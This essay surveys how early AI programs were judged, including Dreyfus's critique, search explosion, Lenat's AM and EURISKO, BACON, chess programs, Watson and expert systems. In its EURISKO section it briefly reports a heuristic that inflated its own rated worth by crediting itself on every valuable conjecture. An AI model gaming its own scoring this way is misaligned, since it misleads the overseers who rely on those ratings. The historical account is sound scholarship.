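Dreyfus expanded the case into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which put more weight on the body. He argued that people act in situations that already make sense to them because they have bodies and needs, so they do not have to work out what is relevant from separate facts. A program has no such help unless someone artificially restricts its surroundings. If he was right, the microworld had removed the main difficulty, which was working out what is relevant.

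### Combinatorial explosion

A method that works in a small world can also fail in a larger one because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with their length. Suppose that a program has 10 choices at each step and must find a sequence that reaches its goal. For 5 steps there are 10⁵ sequences, or 100,000, and a computer that checks a million a second can check them all in a tenth of a second. For 20 steps there are 10²⁰, and the same computer needs 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years. In general there are bᵈ sequences for b choices at each of d steps. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and James Lighthill made it central to his 1973 attack on the field. Faster machines help little, since with 10 choices per step a machine that is a thousand times faster can search only three more steps in the same time.

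Extra knowledge can slow a program down, just as extra steps can. Winograd warned that doubling the number of facts squared the running time of programs that answered questions by searching for a logical proof. This is a problem if the plan is to add facts until the microworld resembles the real one.

The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which choices to ignore. A heuristic that only reduces the number of choices at each step delays the combinatorial explosion but doesn't prevent it. If it cuts the 10 choices to 2, for example, 20 steps give about a million sequences, which take one second to check. But 40 steps take nearly 13 days, and 60 take more than 36,000 years.

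A program can do far better if the heuristic divides a long problem into short ones. Four separate stretches of 5 steps need only 4 × 100,000 checks, which take less than half a second. This works when solving one part does not undo another, which is often but not always true of blocks on a table. Suppose block C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that begins by putting A on B will have to take it off again to put B on C. Such interference is common in everyday life.

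Heuristics also throw away good choices. If a 20-step problem has a single solution, and the heuristic keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, the search has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of keeping the solution. Dreyfus complained that every known heuristic for chess either excluded some good moves or risked a combinatorial explosion. He was right, but excluding a good move matters less in chess than in a problem with one solution, because a player who misses the best move can often win with another.

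In a small enough domain, a program may not need heuristics. The Logic Theorist used them and proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given. As Dreyfus pointed out, Hao Wang's later program proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. The theorems were too easy to show whether heuristics would help with hard ones.

### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert of MIT answered Dreyfus with open contempt in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing him of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Most of Dreyfus's examples came from a 1963 anthology, and some of the programs in it had hardly run and were probably full of bugs.

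Papert also found a mistake in what Dreyfus wrote about combinatorial explosion. Dreyfus had written that checkers programs could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead, which would explain why they played better than chess programs. But a typical checkers position has about seven legal moves, so looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰ sequences, which would take about 2,500 years at a million per second. Arthur Samuel's program played checkers well even though the game also has a combinatorial explosion.

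Papert's best-known answer to Dreyfus was to arrange a chess game in 1967. Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and Papert had him play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game under that quotation, and Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was entitled to say so, but Papert saw that this did not resolve his problem, because Dreyfus had also written that the limit of what computers could do was near. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit had failed in the case he discussed most. If it was not, the limit was somewhere above ordinary human chess, which most researchers could accept.

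Dreyfus's loss to a chess program was good evidence that a few years without progress do not mark a permanent limit. It was also evidence that a program could play decent chess without a human player's feel for the board. It had no bearing on everyday language, where Dreyfus's case was stronger, and it did not answer the first-step objection, since a program can win at chess without being any closer to general intelligence.

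Papert had a better argument about scale. He thought that intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and ways of using it, so nobody should expect much from one programmer with limited computer time. A shortage of money and talented people might explain the disappointments without any limit in principle. This is reasonable, but it also weakens his own side's case, because the successes of such small programs would mean as little as their failures.

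### Brooks's complete robots

Between 1986 and 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed a standard that ruled out microworlds. He wanted researchers to build complete robots that could sense and move on their own, and to test them in ordinary rooms that nobody had prepared. He argued that the hard part of intelligence is deciding what matters in a messy scene. If a person describes the scene to a program as a list of blocks, the person has already done that part and the program only has to search.

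Brooks built his robots in layers. The lowest layer of an early robot kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors without a central model of the room, and it had to work in the laboratory before Brooks added another. A later robot, Herbert, roamed the offices looking for empty drink cans. According to Meaningness, whose author worked on related programs, the older planning programs had made action needlessly difficult because they ignored what a robot could find out just by looking.

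A robot that meets this standard can't owe its success to a simplified world, but its task may still be simplified. Collecting cans, for example, is far narrower than the range of work that people do. Adding layers also becomes harder as their number grows, because a new layer can interfere with any of those below it. Three layers make 3 pairs that might conflict, and thirty make 435. Brooks treated it as an open question how many layers he could add before their interactions became unmanageable. Critics such as the cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted that the approach could extend to activities that depend on things out of sight or in the future, such as planning a journey. The first-step objection therefore applies to Brooks's robots too, though his standard did rule out one common way of overstating progress, which was to simplify the world a program worked in.

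### Dreyfus's case after language models

In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas Dreyfus had called stagnant and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all but problem solving. That exception did not last long, as a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, writing its proofs in ordinary language.

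These results count heavily against what Dreyfus said about digital computers, since language models run on them and everyday language was the clearest example of what he thought they could not handle. The results also count against the importance he gave to the body, because GPT-4.5 has no body and still passed for human in Jones and Bergen's experiment, where conversations could be about anything.

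Hubert Dreyfus's doubts about hand-written rules have held up much better. Nobody extended SHRDLU to a general command of English by adding facts and procedures. Language models instead learn from text, without a programmer specifying in advance what is relevant. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two schools of AI, one built on logic and the other on statistics, and language models clearly descend from the statistical one. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus's 1965 paper generously, taking "digital computer" to mean a digital computer programmed in the symbolic style of the time. Most of the argument holds on that reading, and Dreyfus did quote with approval Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that would work naturally with patterns and "vague similarities". But he expected such a machine to need different hardware, and it turned out to be possible in software.

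The first-step objection still holds, but it is less discouraging than Dreyfus made it seem. RoBERTa was also a first step, and only the larger models that followed it provided evidence that more steps of the same kind would work. SHRDLU's successors never provided such evidence.

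## What a program does and what its author says it does

Winograd put quotation marks around "understands" when he described SHRDLU in 1971. Other programmers used such words without them, as names for parts of their code. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott mocked these names as "wishful mnemonics" and admitted that he used them too. A procedure runs the same way whatever the programmer calls it. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and McDermott thought such a researcher was more likely to fool himself than anyone else. He suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still persuade anyone that it performs part of understanding.

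It is easy to try this on a toy program.

| Author's name | Neutral name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| BELIEFS | G0001 | A list of words with numbers, including "police" (5) and "gun" (6) |
| FEAR | G0002 | A running total |
| UNDERSTAND | G0003 | A procedure that looks up each word of a sentence in G0001 and adds its number to G0002 |
| FLEE | G0004 | A procedure that prints "I want to leave" when G0002 passes 10 |

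If someone types "The police took his gun", the total reaches 11 and the program prints its message. The names in the first column make it seem that the program has recognised a threat and become afraid, while the names in the second show only that it has added two numbers. The only remaining evidence that it recognised a threat is its behaviour, which anyone can test further by typing other sentences. "There are no police here and nobody has a gun" also scores 11 and gets the same message.

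Renaming can't show that a program lacks understanding, since one could give neutral names to the parts of a brain too. It only removes an unsupported argument that the program does understand. McDermott's example was GPS. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) makes the same complaint about tests. Researchers name a set of questions after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension, and a high score then sounds like proof of the general skill.

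McDermott also complained that researchers described programs they hadn't built. A researcher builds version I, finds its faults, works out how version II would fix them, and then writes as if version II were running. Paine (2009), in a column also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, points out that this can hold up later research. The problem already looks solved to a student who wants to build version II, so nobody learns whether the fix works. Such a description gives almost no evidence that an idea is good, because it is about as easy to write for a bad idea as for a good one.

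An unbuilt program can still have value if its description is exact. Newell and Simon first published the Logic Theorist in a notation for an abstract machine that nobody had built, and tested it by having people carry out the steps by hand. A version on a real computer produced its first proof in August 1956. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) reports getting the program running as first published, which would have been impossible from a list of intended improvements.

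### AM and the prime numbers

Douglas Lenat's program AM became the main case in arguments about such claims. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described the program as doing a kind of elementary mathematics research. It proposed new concepts and guessed at relationships between them without being given a problem to solve, and it did not try to prove anything.

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly to do with sets and lists, such as union, deletion and equality. Each concept had about 25 slots, for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on. Lenat left most of the slots empty and supplied about 250 heuristics for choosing which to fill and how. AM kept an agenda of tasks, each with a rating and the reasons for doing it. It took the task with the best reasons, ran the relevant heuristics, and added any new tasks they suggested. If a new concept looked interesting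 enough, AM gave it its own set of slots to fill.

It got from sets to prime numbers roughly as follows:

1. AM looked for examples of equality and found very few. One heuristic recommends loosening a test that fails ten times as often as it succeeds, and AM loosened equality into "has the same length as".
2. Canonize, one of the starting operations, looks for a standard form that makes a loose test agree with a strict one. Two lists have the same length exactly when they become identical once the same symbol replaces every element. So (A B C) became (T T T), which served as the number 3.
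3. AM combined operations on these lists and arrived at multiplication.
4. A heuristic recommends looking at the inverse of any interesting function. The inverse of multiplication gives a number's divisors.
5. Another recommends picking out the cases where a function gives extreme results. Leaving aside 1, the numbers with the fewest divisors have exactly two, and these are the primes.

AM also generated the opposite extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, which has more than any smaller number. These were new to Lenat, though the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them sixty years earlier. AM produced the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It also produced many useless concepts, including an operation that checked whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a set.

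Lenat was fairly careful in describing AM. He wrote that it had found no new mathematics purely on its own, and that by "discovering" a concept he meant that AM had defined it and rated it worth investigating. One appendix has a heading for concepts "never fully implemented", the kind of disclosure McDermott wanted. Other accounts were bolder. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, a 1977 conference paper by Lenat, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. According to the popular book *Machinery of the Mind*, AM ran unattended for several nights and in a sense "reinvented" arithmetic. In the thesis, Lenat wrote that a user could interrupt a run and give a concept a familiar name.

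A larger worry is that Lenat described deriving the heuristics from known discoveries. He worked backwards from each discovery and wrote down a new rule whenever he needed one, and his worked example was the prime numbers. AM's discovery of the primes is therefore weak evidence that its rules could lead to something Lenat did not already have in mind. Lenat ran a better test when he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry and found AM almost as productive there as before.

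Some critics suspected that Lenat had added particular heuristics to get particular discoveries. He answered that the average heuristic had helped with about two dozen discoveries, and the average discovery had used about two dozen heuristics. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), noted that a few rules could still have been used only once, at an important moment. Canonize is an obvious one to check, because it turned lengths into numbers and had heuristics of its own.

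### Ritchie and Hanna's questions

In *AM* (1984), a case study of Lenat's thesis, Ritchie and Hanna tried to work out how Lenat's program produced its results. The thesis presents a tidy design, with one agenda and many small, separate rules attached to concepts. Ritchie and Hanna compared this design with the detailed rules in the appendices and found several places where the two did not match.

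- Some rules proposed new tasks, but the thesis did not make clear when AM ran them. Lenat explained that he kept them in one big list. AM ran the whole list whenever the rating of the best task on the agenda fell below a slowly changing threshold.
- Rules for judging interest should, on the design in the thesis, have belonged to the blank for a concept's worth. Lenat agreed, and said that he hadn't stored them that way in the code but wished he had.
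- Some rules had conditions such as "after trying to" do something else, which an independent rule has no obvious way to check. Lenat said that AM went through the relevant rules twice and kept a record of what it had tried.
- The appendix lists more than 240 rules, but the code had only about 150, some of them very big. Lenat had often written several rules as one lump of code and separated them again for the thesis.
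- The thesis mentioned "hacks", which sounded like special code to get particular results. Lenat said he had meant general tricks for writing and testing small pieces of Lisp, the programming language he used, and regretted the word.

None of this suggests that Lenat faked anything, and he pointed out that the critics had often guessed correctly what the program did. But besides reporting results, the thesis claimed that a few hundred rules of thumb, working through a simple agenda, are enough to guide the invention of worthwhile concepts. If the rules in the code were bigger and more tangled than the rules on paper, a reader can't tell how much of the program's success came from that scheme. The post *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* blames misunderstandings in the criticism on Lenat's informal pseudocode. This supports the critics' complaint that a careful reader could not recover the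 program from the description.

### Lenat and Brown's explanation

Lenat agreed with the moral of the criticism, though he wished that Ritchie and Hanna had dissected someone else's program. He conceded that he had not described the rules in enough detail, but maintained that he had reported the control structure accurately. He answered more fully in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a paper with John Seely Brown that gave a new account of AM's success. This account grew out of AM's failure to invent good heuristics for the fields it opened up. When Lenat tried to make heuristics another subject for AM to explore, he found this much harder than he had expected.

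Their explanation was that AM had really been a program for writing other programs. Each mathematical concept was a short piece of Lisp, and AM made new concepts by editing the code of old ones. For example, the Lisp test for whether two lists are equal amounts to checking that both are empty, or that their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the part about first elements leaves a test that only checks whether the two lists run out at the same time. That is a test for equal length, which is the first step toward numbers.

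John McCarthy designed Lisp around mathematical ideas such as functions and recursion, so the language suits elementary mathematics. A small change to a useful mathematical definition in Lisp often produced another useful definition. The same kind of change to the code for a heuristic almost always produced something useless or worse, because that code was long and undivided, and its structure had no such connection to its subject.

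Suppose, for illustration, that one edit in ten produces a good concept. Two hundred edits would then produce about twenty, and the heuristics would only have to pick out some of them. If instead one edit in ten thousand is good, there is a 98% chance that two hundred edits produce none, and even the best heuristics would have nothing to select.

Lenat first took AM as a sign that heuristics can guide discovery, which might apply to any subject. On the later explanation, AM shows that a program can find good concepts by making small changes if someone provides a language in which good concepts lie close together. That is still an interesting result, but it gives much less reason to expect success in medicine or politics, where nobody has such a language. The later explanation also fits one of Lenat's early experiments, which found that a few concepts, including equality, had a very large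 effect on what AM did.

Lenat and Brown also asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such a program finds. A reader who knows arithmetic sees the list (T T T) as the number 3, but AM had only the operations that applied to the list. This is close to McDermott's complaint, though Lenat had written AM himself.

Other researchers disagreed about how well the field had dealt with AM. In a message to an electronic mailing list, Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, thought Lenat deserved some credit for going back to it at all, since AI researchers usually abandoned a project after brief fame and a handful of examples. Haase also wrote a program, CYRANO, which started with operations on sets and arrived at numbers. This suggests that AM's best-known result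 did not depend on some oddity hidden in Lenat's code.

### EURISKO and the Traveller fleets

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was meant to discover heuristics as well as concepts. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, instead of writing it as a single block of Lisp. This was meant to ensure that a small change would usually produce a meaningful variant. AM had had this advantage by luck, and Lenat now had to engineer it. He also hoped the program could usefully rewrite the code that controlled it, but reported that this "has always resulted in bugs".

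EURISKO became famous for playing the war game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget and then fight. According to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and adjusted the designs and its ratings of each component. Energy guns started at 500 out of 1,000, but EURISKO lowered their rating to 100 after many battles showed how cheaply a ship could armour itself against them. In 1981 its fleet easily won the national tournament, although Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game by hand.

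The organisers changed the rules a week before the next year's contest, and EURISKO won again with a new fleet. They then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time, according to a wiki article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox.

EURISKO's wins are in one way better evidence than AM's discoveries, because other people wrote the rules and designed the opposing fleets, and the names a designer gives a fleet's parts don't affect whether it wins. But Lenat entered the concepts of the game, and every twelve hours or so he looked over the results, threw out heuristics he thought bad, and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone.

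The split of credit between Lenat and EURISKO is a guess, and there was no comparison to measure it. The tournaments showed that Lenat and EURISKO were strong together, but not how much the program's heuristics added. Lenat might have done nearly as well with a battle simulator and no EURISKO, and so might a much simpler program that tried random changes to a fleet and kept the ones that won.

EURISKO's own ratings of its heuristics could also mislead. Lenat recounted that one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, though at first nobody could see what was good about it. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

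EURISKO still needed a person to enter concepts and starting heuristics for every new subject. This was one reason Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge on a huge scale.

### The recovered code

For about forty years few people outside Stanford could check any of this against the programs. Lenat said he had kept no copies. Stanford's library held a printout, Lenat (1975), *AM coding in Interlisp*, but running the program from it would have required a great deal of typing. In November 2023, three months after Lenat's death, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for some file names that Lenat had mentioned in his thesis and found them in an online archive of the Stanford AI Laboratory's old computer files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected Lenat's files while he was alive. The files included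 AM, EURISKO and material for Traveller.

Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version of Lenat's program that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system he used. The program apparently needed almost no changes. In the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that the file containing AM's concepts is much newer than the rest, so anyone who wants the AM of the thesis may have to find an older copy.

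The recovery settles the most basic doubt about EURISKO, which was whether it existed as a working program. It does not confirm the Traveller wins, because Lenat later worked on EURISKO at Xerox and that version is probably lost. But it makes some of the old arguments testable. Someone could run EURISKO overnight without a person removing bad heuristics, or take Canonize out of AM and see whether AM still arrives at the concept of number.

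### Inputs that already contain the answer

A program's author can also do much of the work before the program starts. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made this complaint about BACON, among other programs, in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). BACON, written by Herbert Simon and colleagues, rediscovered scientific laws from data, including Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Its rules for numbers were simple. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them.

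D is a planet's distance from the sun and T is the time it takes to orbit it, both set to 1 for the Earth. For Jupiter, D is 5.2 and T is 11.86. Both are higher than the Earth's, so the program, BACON, tries D/T, which falls to 0.44. D rises as D/T falls, so BACON tries their product, D²/T, which rises to 2.28. Because D²/T also rises as D/T falls, BACON multiplies these two and gets D³/T², which is 1.00 for both planets. BACON has reached Kepler's third law in three steps. Kepler needed years, but much of his work was deciding which quantities mattered, and BACON's developers had given it the right two.

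Chalmers and his co-authors had the same objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which finds analogies by matching descriptions. It could match the solar system with an atom, pairing the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. But a person had written both descriptions using the same relations, such as "attracts" and "revolves around". In their view, people form a description of a situation partly in response to the analogy they are looking for, so a program given finished descriptions skips the hardest part.

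In *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception* (1998), Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and two colleagues replied that SME modeled the matching stage, which they thought researchers could study separately and connect to programs that build descriptions. SME's inputs also contained distractions, such as the fact that water and coffee are both liquids with flat tops, which it has to ignore when comparing water flowing through a pipe with heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. In some later work, other programs produced its descriptions, so nobody had written them with the match in mind.

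They answered with the same complaint about Copycat, a program Hofstadter had developed with Melanie Mitchell. Copycat solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" and builds its descriptions of the letters as it goes. But it works only on letter strings, and its programmers had supplied the concepts it needed, such as "successor" and "group".

The critics were right that matching two hand-written descriptions is poor evidence that a program can discover analogies. Forbus and his colleagues defended well the narrower claim that SME explains how matching works, and descriptions produced by other programs strengthen their case. But a person still had to choose the vocabulary for those programs, and Lenat's experience with Lisp and heuristics suggests that much can depend on that choice.

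## Winning at games and selling products

In a chess tournament, as in EURISKO's war game, the opponent rather than the program's author sets the difficult problems. Paying customers also bring problems the author has never seen. Success in games or sales is therefore less open to the complaint made against BACON and SME, that their users had carefully prepared the inputs. It is harder to say what such success shows about a program's abilities beyond that game or job.

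The boldest answer was that success at a single, sufficiently hard task might show that a machine had general intelligence. People need general intelligence to play excellent chess, the argument goes, so a machine that plays excellent chess must have some too. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But they did not think winning was enough. Ensmenger (2011) notes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, that they also wanted the machine to choose its moves by simulating human thought. Most later chess programmers dropped that condition.

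Newell had grounds for his hopes, since psychologists had found by 1973 that chess players plan, search, evaluate, redefine the problem and learn in several different ways. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that chess involves all of this in people. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a human champion must have learned it with abilities useful for many other things. A chess program need not have learned it, because its designers can do the learning. The first premise of the argument is therefore about people. A conclusion about machines requires the much stronger premise that anything that plays excellent chess has general intelligence, and the study of human players can't support that.

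Chollet describes two ways to give a program skill at a task without any generality. One is to build in knowledge, as when an engineer solves an IQ question and writes the solution as a program. The other is to supply practice data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handle a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough samples it would play well, but it would be useless at anything else. This program resembles Block's table of conversations, except that someone could build it.

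He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills over a broad range. This goes a little too far, because a judge can learn a good deal from a program's performance if he knows that little knowledge or data went into building it. But the programs in the famous contests were built with substantial amounts of knowledge or data.

### Chess as a fruit fly

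In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is easy to study and much of what they learn from it holds for other animals. Chess would be similarly useful to AI research if methods that worked on it also worked on other problems.

Claude Shannon described two methods for computer chess in 1950. A Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, while a Type B program follows up only the promising ones. Shannon preferred Type B, which he thought closer to human play, and wrongly expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. Type A programs were reliable and easy to write, and they improved as computers got faster. They also benefited from alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. After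 a Type A program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

McCarthy (1989) was already complaining that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science. After Deep Blue's victory he returned to the subject in a book review, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997). If geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, he wrote, they would have some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He thought the programmers had neglected three things that people do and that harder problems would require:

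- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that examining everything worked better.
- People remember that a move failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could use such analogies, but later ones rejected the same moves millions of times.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and think about each part before considering how they interact. Chess programs always treated the board as a whole.

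McCarthy illustrated the last point with an imaginary game of chess on a board four times as wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess. Suppose the wide board offers 160 moves at each turn instead of 40, and a computer checks 200 million positions a second. It would take about 23 hours to check all 160⁶ sequences of six turns. If the computer could treat the board as four separate ones, it would need only 4 × 40⁶ checks, which would take about 82 seconds.

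His remedy was to hold tournaments with strict limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to find better methods. Funders did not help much. In the 1970s McCarthy told a DARPA manager how a student's work on checkmates could help in recognizing complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support".

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue was a Type A program that examined 200 million positions a second, using 30 processors with 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. It usually looked six to eight moves ahead. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. IBM's team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped them. Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½, and IBM soon took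 the machine apart.

Little of this was useful outside chess. According to IndustryWeek, the computer that housed the chess chips was a commercial model, and similar ones were doing hundreds of scientific and business tasks at more than 2,800 sites. But the computer was general-purpose before anyone used it for chess. The special chips and the evaluation function made it a champion, and they had no other use. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a plan for research on general systems, uses Deep Blue as its standard example of a narrow system.

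Many commentators denied that Deep Blue was intelligent at all, because it only searched "blindly" through moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought this was a bad reason. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not intelligent, so the workings of a truly intelligent computer will look just as blind. A grandmaster's skill, for example, might come mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. This would look like insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but a computer doing the same thing would look laborious. McDermott thought the right objection was that Deep Blue's abilities were narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won, so he called it "a little bit" intelligent.

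A later program made a better case for games. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and learned each by playing against itself. At chess it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, because it used a neural network to pick out promising moves. This was finally Shannon's Type B, and it bears out McCarthy's belief that a program could play at champion level with far less searching. It did not save much computing, though, because training and running the network took a great deal. McCarthy had also thought that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary for Go". AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 without a separate routine for this, though its network may have learned something similar.

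In 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. Since then DeepMind has adapted their method to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices, and AlphaProof, a later system based on it, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to recast each new subject as something like a game, with legal moves and a reliable way to tell success from failure. Even so, this is the kind of transfer Kronrod hoped for. Deep Blue's victory gave no reason to expect it, because AlphaZero's method was different from Deep Blue's.

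### Watson on television and in hospitals

IBM's next public contest was much broader. In February 2011 its Watson system played *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with clues on almost any subject, against two of the show's greatest champions. Watson finished with $77,147, Ken Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600. The program collected many possible answers from a large store of text and scored each one on many measures. It had learned from old clues how much weight to give each measure.

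One of Watson's mistakes became famous. The clue, under the heading "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Adams and his co-authors point out that any frequent flyer in the United States would have known. The facts are also in any encyclopedia, so Watson could have learned them without travelling. IBM attributed the mistake to Watson having learned from past games not to rely much on the headings.

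Adams and his co-authors also said that Watson could not simply be taught a new field such as insurance. Engineers would have to reprogram much of it, and people would have to score relevant data by hand. IBM had chosen medicine as an early market, and the results there largely supported this view. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project to advise on treatment, but university auditors reported in 2016 that doctors were not using the system with patients. Specialists in New York wrote training cases by hand for another product, Watson for Oncology, and many of the cases described imaginary patients. In 2018 the news site *STAT* published internal IBM documents that described some of that product's recommendations as unsafe. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

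Some of Watson's trouble in Houston arose because the hospital changed its records system during the project, which had nothing to do with Watson's intelligence. But cancer treatment also had nothing comparable to the enormous archive of *Jeopardy!* clues with agreed answers. Watson's victory showed that its method worked across many topics when the questions kept the same form and there were plenty of old ones to learn from, and neither condition held in a hospital.

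### What a sale can show

The most celebrated commercial program of the expert-system boom was R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who wrote about Deep Blue and wishful mnemonics) built it in the late 1970s for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The company sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, and orders often left out a cable or a power supply. R1 took an order, added what was missing and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. A typical rule added a power supply of the right voltage if the modules in a cabinet needed one and there was room for it. R1 did very little searching, because its rules determined the next action at almost every step.

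DEC put R1 to work in 1980 and called it XCON. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, and published estimates of DEC's savings range from $25 million to $40 million a year. But the program needed constant updating because DEC kept bringing out new products. It grew from fewer than 800 rules to about 6,200 by 1987, and around half of them changed every year.

A commercial success like this can be evidence that a program is useful, robust or general. A useful program is worth more to its owner than it costs. A robust one copes with ordinary cases outside the laboratory, and a general one can take on new kinds of work without its builders starting over. XCON was clearly useful and, with that upkeep, fairly robust. It was not general, since it could not configure even DEC's next computer until somebody wrote the rules. (Researchers later rebuilt part of it in Soar, a design meant to support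 many kinds of task.) Usefulness and robustness are not enough to show progress toward human-level AI, since a pocket calculator has both.

Commercial evidence is strongest for robustness, because satisfying users is much harder than arranging a good demonstration. Schank (1991), in *Where's the AI?*, said that SHRDLU worked on 31 examples and remarked that anyone could match 31 sentences to 31 responses with a day's programming. If a program handles 31 cases without a failure, and they are a random sample of what users bring, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 10% of such cases. But if its developer chose the cases, its failure rate on others could be anything.

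By the late 1990s there was also a lot of evidence that AI was useful. Hundreds of organisations were using thousands of AI programs, mostly for diagnosis, advice or scheduling. The US Defense Department estimated that one scheduling program had saved it more during the 1991 Gulf War than it had ever spent on AI. The typical program did one narrow, repetitive job in surroundings that rarely changed, and talented people had built it specially for that job. They could seldom move knowledge from one program to another. Fitting a program more closely to its users made it more useful but also harder to reuse.

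A sale alone may not even show that a product is useful, because people buy things before they have tried them. Schank described how this happened with expert systems. Venture capitalists wanted a product that a company could sell 100,000 times, rather than custom work it could sell only once, so the companies sold "shells", which were expert systems without the knowledge. A shell contained an "inference engine", a fairly simple program that applied whatever rules the customer wrote. Buyers took this engine to be the AI, but the hard part was finding out what an expert knew and how to represent it, which buyers now had to do themselves. Shells sold well at first, though customers could build little of any complexity with them.

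Researchers were uneasy while funding was still coming in. Drew McDermott opened the 1984 panel on the coming "AI winter" by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years (*The Dark Ages of AI*, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Schank and R1's creator were both on the panel.

### The cost of the next job

Schank had learned about commercial work from his own programs. In 1978 his group at Yale built FRUMP, which extracted the gist of news stories. It covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly 75% of the stories about them. A military sponsor wanted to use it, so the group hired people to add knowledge, but after a year it was only slightly more robust. Schank then started a company, which produced ATRANS, a program that read messages about international money transfers. Several banks used it, and in the late 1980s participants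 at a Defense Department meeting counted it among only three AI programs in military use. But it was essentially FRUMP limited to one narrow subject, and it took about thirty person-years of work on top of the earlier research. Much of that work went into details such as the abbreviations for bank names, and the company's programmers asked where the AI was.

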